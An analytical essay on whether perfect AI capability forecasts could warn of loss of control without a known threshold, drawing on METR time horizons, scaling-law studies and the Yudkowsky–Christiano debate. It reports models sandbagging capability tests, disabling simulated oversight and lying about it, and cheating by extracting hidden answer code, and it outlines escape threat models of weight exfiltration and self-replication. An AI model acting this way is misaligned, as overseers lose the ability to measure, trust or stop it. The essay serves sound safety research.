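# Whether perfect AI capability forecasts would help if no one knows where loss of control becomes possible

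## Loss of control, its threshold, and the plan to learn from weaker systems

Capability forecasting means trying to predict, before an AI system is trained, what it will be able to do. One reason to do this is the risk of what researchers call loss of control, in which one or more AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The hope is that people who knew what each new system could do would see the danger coming. The easiest way to examine whether they would is to look at a single decision.

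Suppose a lab is about to train its next model and has a perfect forecast of how often the model will succeed at each task on a specified list. The model will fix 95% of bugs of a given difficulty in a large program, complete a month-long engineering project about half the time, and break into a well-defended company network in 30% of attempts. The lab's director must decide whether to start training. If those abilities together would let the model permanently escape human control, she should prepare first or not build it. If they would not, waiting costs money and delays any benefits from the model. What can she conclude from the list?

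*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading AI models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It draws on figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The models remain weaker than people at work that calls for judgement. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the share of its two-to-four-hour research tasks that AI agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

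### Capability and propensity

A capability is what an AI system can do on a specified task if it tries, or if someone makes it try. The definition includes the second case because a test score can understate what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. The low scores reflected how the models behaved in the test, and anyone who found a way to elicit the capability could still have used it.

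A propensity is what an AI system tends to do when it has the choice. An experiment in the same review shows how propensity can differ from capability. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it used that skill for something its trainers had never intended. AI researchers call a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A harmful propensity can also arise when a person instructs a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of it.

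None of this assumes that AI systems experience anything. Bengio and colleagues leave that question open and define the capabilities relevant to loss of control by a system's observable outputs and their effects. The word "try" in the definition of capability also refers only to outputs. A system tries to do something when its outputs steer towards that result and adjust to obstacles.

### Active and passive loss of control

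People use "loss of control" for different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, policy proposals and research papers, and found no consensus. The definition in a bill before the US Senate covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where people can regain control afterwards. The Singapore Consensus, a joint statement on research priorities in AI safety, applies the term only when there is "no clear path to regaining control".

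Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios into three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

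Only the Singapore wording fits the laboratory's problem. It requires much more than a deviation from instructions, but less than extinction. An agent that deletes a customer database against instructions falls short of it, because the operators can switch the agent off and restore the data. An AI system that keeps itself running on scattered servers, where nobody can find all the copies or shut them down, meets the definition even if it has killed no one.

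Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines the means by which people oversee it. Bengio and colleagues report small laboratory versions of this, in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions until they no longer exercise the control they formally have. The same review describes a small-scale example of the habit behind this. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people who labelled data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

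The question about forecasts concerns active loss of control. This requires a system able to defeat people who want to stop it, so it makes sense to ask how capable such a system would have to be. Passive loss of control depends mostly on how much people choose to rely on AI systems, and a fairly weak system could cause it if enough institutions deferred to it.

### The threshold

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do so. The relevant capabilities include making and carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring, and copying itself to new machines. In their February 2026 review, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but at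 levels too low for loss of control.

The threshold is the least capability, given the defences of the time, at which an AI system that tried to escape human control for good could succeed. The definition fixes two of the three conditions in order to isolate the other. It assumes the worst about propensity, namely that the system tries. It takes the defences as they stand. What remains is the question of how much capability would be enough. In symbols, if *c* is the system's capability and *D* the state of the defences, then an escape could succeed when *c* ≥ *T*(*D*), where *T* is the threshold. (A single number for capability is a simplification, since a system may be strong at deception and weak at long projects, and the abilities may combine in ways that are hard to foresee.)

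*T* depends on *D*, so the threshold is not a property of the model alone. Defences include everything that helps prevent a system's lasting escape: limits on what it may do, monitoring of its actions, the security of other people's computers, and someone's readiness to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues single out three features of the setting in which a system works: the importance of the systems it touches, such as a power grid; its access to channels like the internet or cloud computing; and its permissions, for example to run programs or move money. A model with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that the same model lacks when it answers customers' questions in a chat window.

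Suppose a model's capability is 60 on an invented 100-point scale, and strict permissions and careful monitoring hold the threshold at 75. The model could not escape if it tried. Its owner then gives it administrator rights over the data centre where it runs, and the threshold drops to 55. The model is now past the threshold, although its capability has not changed. Defences can also raise the threshold. In tests that the review cites, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing. If cloud companies made those checks harder, a system would need more capability to get through, and the threshold would rise for every model.

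Stix and colleagues describe a related "state of vulnerability", which society enters when advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control if something such as misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into more sensitive work with wider permissions. If that happens, the threshold could fall while capability rises towards it. Crossing the threshold would not itself be a disaster, since people would stay in charge as long as the system did not try to escape or malfunction badly. But their safety would then depend on how the system behaves, because they could no longer count on stopping it.

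### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote a book about the danger of that position, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, which would threaten human survival. Developers train modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process produces drives that nobody chose and that diverge from human wellbeing once a system has more power than it had in training.

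The book divides the history of AI into two periods. In the first, called Before, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, called After, an AI system or a group of them could kill everyone if it were disposed to. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that developers must align an AI system Before, and that the alignment must then hold After, in conditions where nobody could have tested it. This boundary differs slightly from the threshold for loss of control, because a system might manage to escape for good and still lack the means to kill everyone. With either boundary, though, developers need a system that has crossed it to be safe, and all their evidence comes from systems that haven't.

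They illustrate this with a co-worker named Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abuses the post. The trial would not settle much, because the neighbours are watching and can still overpower Bob and refuse him the job. He may behave well in the town because he has no better option, and his options would be different once he commanded an army.

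Developers might try to get around this by fooling a weaker AI system into treating an escape route as real and training it not to take the route. But according to the supplement, a system weak enough to be fooled differs from one strong enough to find or build a real escape route and understand it in detail. Developers might also try to read a system's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity to escape. That prediction would rest on a theory of how such minds work, which developers could not truly test until the opportunity was real. If AI systems design their own successors, the theory would have to cover those too.

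Yudkowsky and Soares add a story from physics. Aliens promise Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery, and destruction if it fails. Scientists then discover Newton's mechanics, which predicts nearly everything they can measure. They would have plenty of evidence in favour of launching, but the launch would fail because Newton's laws break down at speeds close to that of light. The only earlier hints would be small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers sometimes succeed on what the supplement calls "the first critical try" when they have a solid understanding of what they are building, but they think AI research is nowhere near that.

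All of this rests on the single-shot premise that the first system past the threshold must be safe without any earlier failure of that kind to learn from. The premise does not require a sudden leap in capability, because some model is the first to pass the threshold however small the steps between models. Under this premise, researchers can still learn from weaker systems, but they cannot observe a successful escape, which is the failure that matters most.

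### Learning from weaker systems

The opposing plan is iterative deployment. Developers release gradually more capable systems and correct the faults they find in each before releasing the next. For example, a model that drafts emails might leak private messages when a stranger hides instructions in a web page. Its developer would fix the weakness and check for it in the next model. Later models work unsupervised for a day, then for weeks, with more at stake each time, and each has faults that its predecessor was too limited to show. The plan relies on release because laboratory tests miss some faults. Bengio and colleagues note that some problems with AI agents may appear only in real use.

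The same method is meant to work for propensities. Supporters of the plan expect that if models were acquiring a tendency to deceive their users or dodge monitoring, it would show up in increasingly large failures long before any model could escape for good. Developers would then have many chances to study the tendency and find out which remedies keep working as models grow stronger. On this view, the Bob of the story holds a long series of real posts, each a little more powerful than the last, instead of going straight from mock dictator of a town to ruler of a country. People watch how he behaves in each post.

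Forecasting matters to both sides. Anyone who accepts the single-shot premise needs to know which training run will produce the first system past the threshold, because all preparations for that system must be finished before it exists. Someone who relies on iterative deployment needs to know how large the next step is, and whether people could still survive and correct a fault in the next model. In either case, if the laboratory's director could recognise the dangerous system from the list on her desk, she could act before training began. She could delay the run, cut the permissions the model would receive, or tighten security around the computers that would hold it. She could also use the time to study the present model, which she can still switch off.

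## What a perfect capability forecast would contain

The list on the director's desk is only one kind of perfect forecast. A forecaster might correctly predict a single statistic about her next model, its test results, or everything it would ever do. Some of these would be much more useful to her than others, so this section works through five possible forecasts of the same model, from weakest to strongest.

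### From training loss to a list of tasks

The weakest forecast gives only the model's training loss. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 20% gives 1.61. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. Developers usually also measure validation loss, which is the loss on text they kept out of training.

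Suppose the director knows for certain that her model will reach a loss of 1.61. It will then typically give the correct next token a probability of about 20%. She can compare that with earlier models, but she can't work out from it whether the model could break into a company network. Loss is also an average, so it hides differences between models. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can reach the same loss although their losses on individual tokens follow different distributions, which may reflect different abilities. For example, one model might predict program code better than the other but legal prose worse.

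A stronger forecast gives the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The director might learn that her model will solve 92% of a set of programming problems and correctly answer 88% of a set of science questions. This is closer to what she wants to know, but it covers only tests that somebody has written. Short questions with known answers don't test whether the model could spend a month working on a plan that other people are trying to stop.

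She would learn more from a forecast of the length of task that the model can complete. METR measures this as a "time horizon", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR estimates from their times how long each task takes a human expert. AI models attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which has the form

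*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human the time *t*, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, and a model may need much less time.

The director's model will complete a month-long project about half the time, so its 50% horizon is about 160 working hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. For her model that would be 32 hours, which makes *k* about 0.86. If the same curve held at very high reliability, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 46 minutes. Which figure should worry her depends on what happens after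 a failure. The model would need to be reliable if it got only one attempt before its operators shut it down, but much less so if a thousand copies could each try unnoticed, because only one would have to succeed.

A time horizon also leaves out which tasks the model can do. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeed in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involve writing the software that runs finished models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)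 reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

The director's list fills this gap, because it gives a success rate for every specified task. From here on, "perfect forecast" means a list of this kind, which is the most useful sense of the term. But the list doesn't show how tasks combine. Suppose her model breaks into the network in 30% of attempts, obtains a password by deception in 60%, and copies itself to a new machine in 90%. If an escape needed all three, and they were independent, she could multiply the rates and get about 16%. But a break-in may alert a security team, making the later steps harder. There may also be an escape route that avoids all three tasks, or uses one that nobody thought to specify.

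### A forecast of everything the model would do

The strongest forecast would give the outcome of every situation in which anyone might place the model. One entry would describe an uneventful week of answering customers' questions. Another would describe what follows if an employee copies the model to a rented server and instructs it to spread. Some entries would cover attempts by the model to escape human control permanently, against the defences of the time. If any of these attempts ended with copies that nobody could find or shut down, the director could tell from the forecast that her model was past the threshold.

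If we assume that someone has this forecast, we also assume that they know whether the model could escape, and therefore where the threshold is. So the claim that a forecast gives no warning unless we know where the threshold is can apply only to weaker forecasts, which predict loss, benchmark scores, time horizons or success rates on specified tasks.

"Escape human control for good" would be hard to add to the director's list of tasks, because a specified task needs a fixed starting position and a test of success. Researchers can supply both for a break-in by building a copy of a company's network. For a lasting escape, the starting position is the world at the time, including the cloud companies, security teams and governments that would respond to what the model did. The escape succeeds only if all of them fail to stop it. To forecast this correctly, a forecaster would need to know how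 they would respond, which is the knowledge that makes the strongest forecast so strong. The boundary is a matter of degree, though. A break-in against a live security team also depends on how people respond, but it is still a specified task, and a list with many such tasks would bring the director closer to her answer.

The strongest forecast would also specify the model's propensities, which the weaker forecasts leave out. The director can't use a 30% success rate for break-ins to infer how often the model would break into a network nobody had asked it to touch. Two models with identical lists could behave very differently if one respected limits on its access and the other ignored them whenever that made its task easier.

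### Predicting task performance from loss

Forecasters can't yet produce anything close to the director's list. They do best at predicting training loss. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extend the curve to a larger model. A common form is *L* = *αC*^(−*β*), where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *L* is the part of the loss that more training can remove, and *α* and *β* are constants estimated from the small models. If *β* were 0.05, ten times as much computation would cut *L* by about 11%.

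Predicting task performance from loss is much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined how performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as loss fell. Performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily, or showed no trend.

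They also found that the trend can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of questions within a conversation, models trained on a text collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection. When the team measured loss on program code instead, the order reversed. The trend can also depend on the test's set-up, such as the number of answer choices. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean curve in one earlier study and an irregular one in another. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods may overcome some of these problems.

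Hu and colleagues have since shown that better methods improve forecasts. They trained a neural network to forecast the test scores of other models from the first fifth of their training runs. The network uses the probabilities that a model gives to individual tokens, rather than the model's average loss. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the network's error was 2.02 points. The standard curve's error was 3.57 points, barely better than the 3.87 points from repeating the average score of earlier models.

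An average error of two points would be good enough for many purposes. But the models in these tests had at most 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the tasks were existing benchmarks. The method also can't produce a forecast until a fifth of the training run is done, which is too late for a director deciding whether to start the run.

### Sudden abilities and smoother measures

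Some abilities seem to appear without warning. Models of increasing size score close to zero on a task, and then a slightly larger one does well. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Forecasts based on smaller models might miss a dangerous ability that emerged this way.

Part of the suddenness can come from how researchers score tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each step. If that chance is 50%, the model completes the whole task about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it completes 11%, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. The ability would seem to appear from almost nothing if researchers counted only finished tasks, even though scoring each step would show steady improvement. Small tests add to the effect, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually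 score zero out of a hundred.

This suggests that forecasters could predict an apparently sudden ability if they tracked the right underlying measure. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested how far this works for multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities of the listed answers to add up to one, and fell further when they scored each answer only as right or wrong.

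This is because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, three models of increasing size might give the correct answer probabilities of 2%, 6% and 18%, and the most likely wrong answer 1%, 9% and 12%. The probability of the correct answer rises steadily, but the second model gets the question wrong while the first and third get it right. A forecaster would need to predict how both probabilities change, which Schaeffer and colleagues think might be possible. They also found that a finer score that accounts for the probabilities behind each answer did not restore the lost predictability. Lourie and colleagues note that some sudden improvements persist even when researchers change the metric.

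Smoother measures are most useful when researchers know how a task breaks down into parts they can score, as they often do for a programming project. For a lasting escape from human control, they would have to guess the parts, and a capable system might find a route that doesn't involve them.

### Three time horizons for one model

Forecasts also need accurate measurements of existing models, and these have become harder to get. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons. The model often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

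The result depends on how METR counts those attempts. If they count as failures, which is METR's standard practice, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If they count as successes, it exceeds 270 hours. The largest figure is more than 23 times the smallest, a difference of over 16 months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports.

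METR considers none of these numbers robust. The model's propensity to cheat made its capability hard to measure, and it is unclear how to count the cheating. Copying an answer does not show whether a model could do the work itself, and gaining access to hidden files is a capability that could matter in an escape. METR nevertheless concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors on software and research tasks.

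Cheating isn't the only source of error. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR's November update added longer tasks, but the estimates also depend on how long humans take to complete the tasks, which is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

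The trend is therefore better established than any one model's position on it, but the director would need that position to compare her model with a threshold. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

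### The record of expert forecasts

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI systems can already do to some degree, but misses tasks they can't yet do. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and reading comprehension, which had become some of AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

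For abilities that don't yet exist, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. He assumes that developers will find algorithms as good as the brain's after spending a total of between 10^30 and 10^45 operations, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that other considerations should raise the estimate again. This forecasts when AI might match people in general, so the director could not derive a list of tasks from it.

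Recent forecasts have had mixed results as well. In November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times, starting roughly where his ended. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't easily check METR's finding.

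*AI 2027*, a prominent 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, erred the other way. It projected that by now AI models would complete software tasks that take people months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares this with research work inside AI companies, where he estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He concludes that the scenario overestimated task length by more than a factor of 100. Part of that gap arises because the scenario used METR's scale, which is based on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to them. Someone who knows the work might be up to ten times faster, so the scenario would still be off by a factor of ten or more.

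METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that it was on trend. But the estimate's range was 75 to 350 minutes, wide enough to include results well above or below the trend.

The argument that forecasts give no warning does not depend on any of these failures. Suppose forecasters overcome them all, and every line of the director's list is correct before training begins. She would then know how often her model will succeed at each task anyone has specified, but she would still have to work out whether a model with those abilities could escape.

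## The argument that a forecast without a threshold gives no warning

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an online chat about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected gradual progress with many visible stages, while Yudkowsky expected the most important changes to come abruptly. Readers discussed the question in the comments on the transcript, and one exchange there directly concerns the director's problem. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) later retold the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and quoted parts of the main comments.

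The argument began with a chart in which Matthew Barnett plotted the progress of language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3, which had astonished many people in 2020, was only a year or two ahead of the earlier trend. The chart showed perplexity, which is *e*^*L* when the loss is *L*. A loss of 1.61 is therefore a perplexity of 5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

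Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, replied that the chart left out everything that made GPT-3 important. On a related scale, a model that scored 0.95 was a toy and one that scored 0.90 was largely useless, and nobody could have predicted from those scores that a model at 0.80 would be useful. Gwern then imagined a forecaster who could extend the line as far as anyone liked. The forecaster still couldn't say at what score a model could "hack computers and escape onto the Internet", when models would solve a well-known benchmark, or which ability would come next.

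Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern. He accepted that smooth trends might lie beneath the jumps, and that people could use them to predict the jumps "if you'd watched it all happen on a few other planets" and had seen where on the line each jump fell. He also cited a forecast that lacked such a reference point. The roboticist Hans Moravec had correctly predicted that by about 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would perform ten trillion operations per second, plausibly as many as a human brain, but his forecast gave no date for AI that could think like a person.

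Christiano called Yudkowsky's reply "totally bogus". He said he was happy to predict benchmark scores, the number of jobs AI would do and how much money people would pay for it, and that Yudkowsky should propose better measures if he thought those were the wrong ones.

The director's list would have satisfied Gwern on most points. It covers the benchmarks, the programming and the hacking, including the model's success rate at breaking into a defended network. It doesn't cover the second half of Gwern's first question, whether a model that can do all this can also escape.

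### Four premises

The argument that the director's list gives her no warning runs as follows:

1. A perfect forecast lists what the next system will be able to do, and how reliably.
2. A warning has to give people grounds for thinking that the system is past the threshold.
3. The list does not show which abilities are enough for loss of control.
4. People cannot learn this from systems below the threshold.

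The forecast therefore gives no warning, however accurate it is. A warning here is information that arrives in time and gives someone a reason to act differently. The list reaches the director before training starts, so the dispute is about whether it gives her a reason to act differently.

### Adding the missing tasks

Christiano's challenge also works as an objection to premise 1. If critics think the list omits something important, they should name it, and the forecaster can then predict that too. Researchers have often found ways to measure qualities that seemed too vague at first. One commenter replying to Yudkowsky cited a paper on a Google chatbot. As the chatbot's perplexity fell, people rated its answers as more sensible and specific, and the relationship was almost linear. Alexander suggests a measure closer to the danger, the destructiveness of the worst weapon an AI system has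 invented. Another commenter in the thread found it a bit suspicious that the supposedly sudden changes were also the hard ones to measure.

Yudkowsky thought people mostly recognise the right milestones afterwards. GPT-3 mattered partly because users could get it to do a new task by writing a suitable prompt, without retraining it. A list of tasks drawn up in 2018 might easily have left that out, and a perfect forecast of every item on the list would then have missed one of the model's most important abilities.

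A lasting escape is a further problem because people have thought of it but can't specify it as a task. The forecaster can add parts of an escape to the list, but the director would still have to judge whether those parts together amount to a lasting escape. Christiano's challenge therefore narrows the gap that premise 1 describes but doesn't close it.

### Reasons to act short of proof

Premise 2 sets a higher standard for a warning than people usually do. Suppose a lorry driver comes to a bridge with no posted weight limit. Lorries of up to 10 tonnes cross it every day, and his weighs 40. He may not think the bridge is likely to collapse, but he still has a good reason to turn round, because a collapse is much more probable under his lorry than under the others. In the same way, the list might persuade the director that an escape has become more probable. That could be reason enough to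 delay training, even if she still thinks the model probably couldn't escape.

A defender of the argument can reply that the driver has a rough idea of what wooden bridges can bear, while nobody has a comparable idea of what the world's defences against AI can bear. The example also depends on the jump from 10 tonnes to 40. If developers move in small steps, the next lorry weighs 11 tonnes and the one after it 12, and each driver can point to the lorry that has just crossed safely. Drivers who know exactly what their lorries weigh but have no idea where the limit is have no more reason to stop at 12 tonnes than at 11 or 30.

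Yudkowsky was worried because he didn't know where the danger began, and he would have been about as worried whatever anyone had forecast for the next model. He wrote in the 2021 discussion that he would not be surprised if the final stage of AI development began in 2022, because the warning signs might become obvious only in retrospect. A director who shared his view would want to prepare before every training run, and her reason for doing so would not come from the forecasts.

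The objection still succeeds against premise 2 as it stands. A forecast can warn anyone who has even a rough opinion about where the threshold lies. If the director thinks a model that breaks into 30% of defended networks is much more likely to be past the threshold than one that breaks into 3%, she learns something when she reads 30% on her list. Whether she learns enough to change her decision depends on how bad a disaster would be and what she would lose by waiting. The argument needs the stronger claim that people know too little about the threshold for any forecast to change their decisions.

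### Deriving the threshold from threat models

People might work out where the threshold is by analysing threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about. In a threat model for escape, a system might copy its own weights (the numbers that training adjusted) out of the developer's network, obtain money, rent computers, set up copies of itself, and move them faster than anyone can shut them down. An analyst with a perfect forecast could look up the success rate for each step. On this view, the analyst could then calculate the threshold from those rates, much as an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will hold from the strength of its beams. If so, premise 3 is false.

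A capability forecast can warn analysts about loss of control only if they know roughly which abilities an escape requires. Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control and found wide differences on this point. Some researchers appear to think that loss of control becomes possible once AI systems are more intelligent than humans. Others refer to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", without specifying how capable it must be.

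Stix and colleagues also searched 130 publications for detailed scenarios and found 40 that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction. The estimate depended on each scenario's outcome and not on the abilities that led to it, so the figure of 12 is only indirect evidence of how many scenarios an analyst could use to locate the threshold. Stix and colleagues chose not to discuss capability thresholds or how capabilities combine. Because the role of capabilities and propensities is so poorly understood, they based their advice on what people can control directly: where they use an AI system, which resources it can reach and what they permit it to do.

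Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on exactly which combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. Their incomplete list of seven candidates includes persuasion and the ability to infer what other people believe. They also find it difficult to assess how capable a model must be before its likelihood of undermining control justifies compulsory safeguards. That is a slightly different threshold, since a government might want safeguards well before escape was possible. They add that even if experts agreed on the levels, capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well, so it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed either threshold. They name the lack of detailed threat models as one of the main gaps in the evidence.

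In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence for eight abilities and tendencies taken from published threat models: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how developers reward the system), self-preservation, situational awareness (using knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances) and strategic deception. They assessed 19 studies that had tested AI systems for one or more of these.

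Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study's test measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered all of the property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each answer as reasonable, as a reason for caution, or as insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were "caution", the property became "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the result pointed. If most were "reasonable", it could be labeled "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". They then combined the studies on each property.

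Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the only two studies had opposite results. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible because the study with the best method found evidence against it. Stricter scoring changed that label to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use.

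These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that they are not probabilities. The studies covered only models available up to mid-2025. Researchers disagree even about what existing systems can do. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on partly overlapping research, concluded that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues think the studies that report situational awareness can't separate a model's knowledge of itself from facts it has memorised.

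A perfect forecast would resolve much of this uncertainty. The director would no longer need to judge from two conflicting studies whether a model can copy itself, because her list would include its success rate under specified conditions. But Uuk and colleagues also declined to combine their eight judgements into one about loss of control, and their reason would still apply if every judgement were certain. In the threat models, these eight properties are necessary for loss of control, but nobody has shown that a system with all eight could cause it, and no validated model specifies how they combine.

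Threat models can still help the director recognise when a model is past the threshold. If an analyst finds a complete escape route and the model can reliably manage every step against current defences, the director has strong grounds for thinking it is. But if the model fails on every route analysts have described, she can't conclude that it is safe, since it might find another.

Premise 3 therefore describes present knowledge fairly, but better threat models could make it false. Experts disagree about the threshold, but they aren't totally ignorant of it. Bengio and colleagues were confident that the systems they reviewed could not cause loss of control, so they placed the threshold above those systems, though they could not tell how far above.

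### Learning from failed escapes

People could also find the threshold through experience. Replying to Yudkowsky about self-improving AI, Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. The same reasoning seems to apply to escape. Systems that could evade control for an hour, and then for a week, should come before one that could evade it permanently. Each short escape would show which defences had failed and what stopped the system. If so, premise 4 is wrong, because people could learn where the threshold is from systems that haven't reached it.

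Yudkowsky answered with an example from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, each neutron produces some average number of new neutrons, called the multiplication factor. Suppose two reactions of almost identical design each start with a million neutrons. After 10,000 generations, the one with a factor of 0.999 would have only about 45 left and be dying out, while the one with a factor of 1.001 would have about 22 billion and explode. He concluded that a small improvement in an AI system could also make the difference between a harmless result and a disastrous one.

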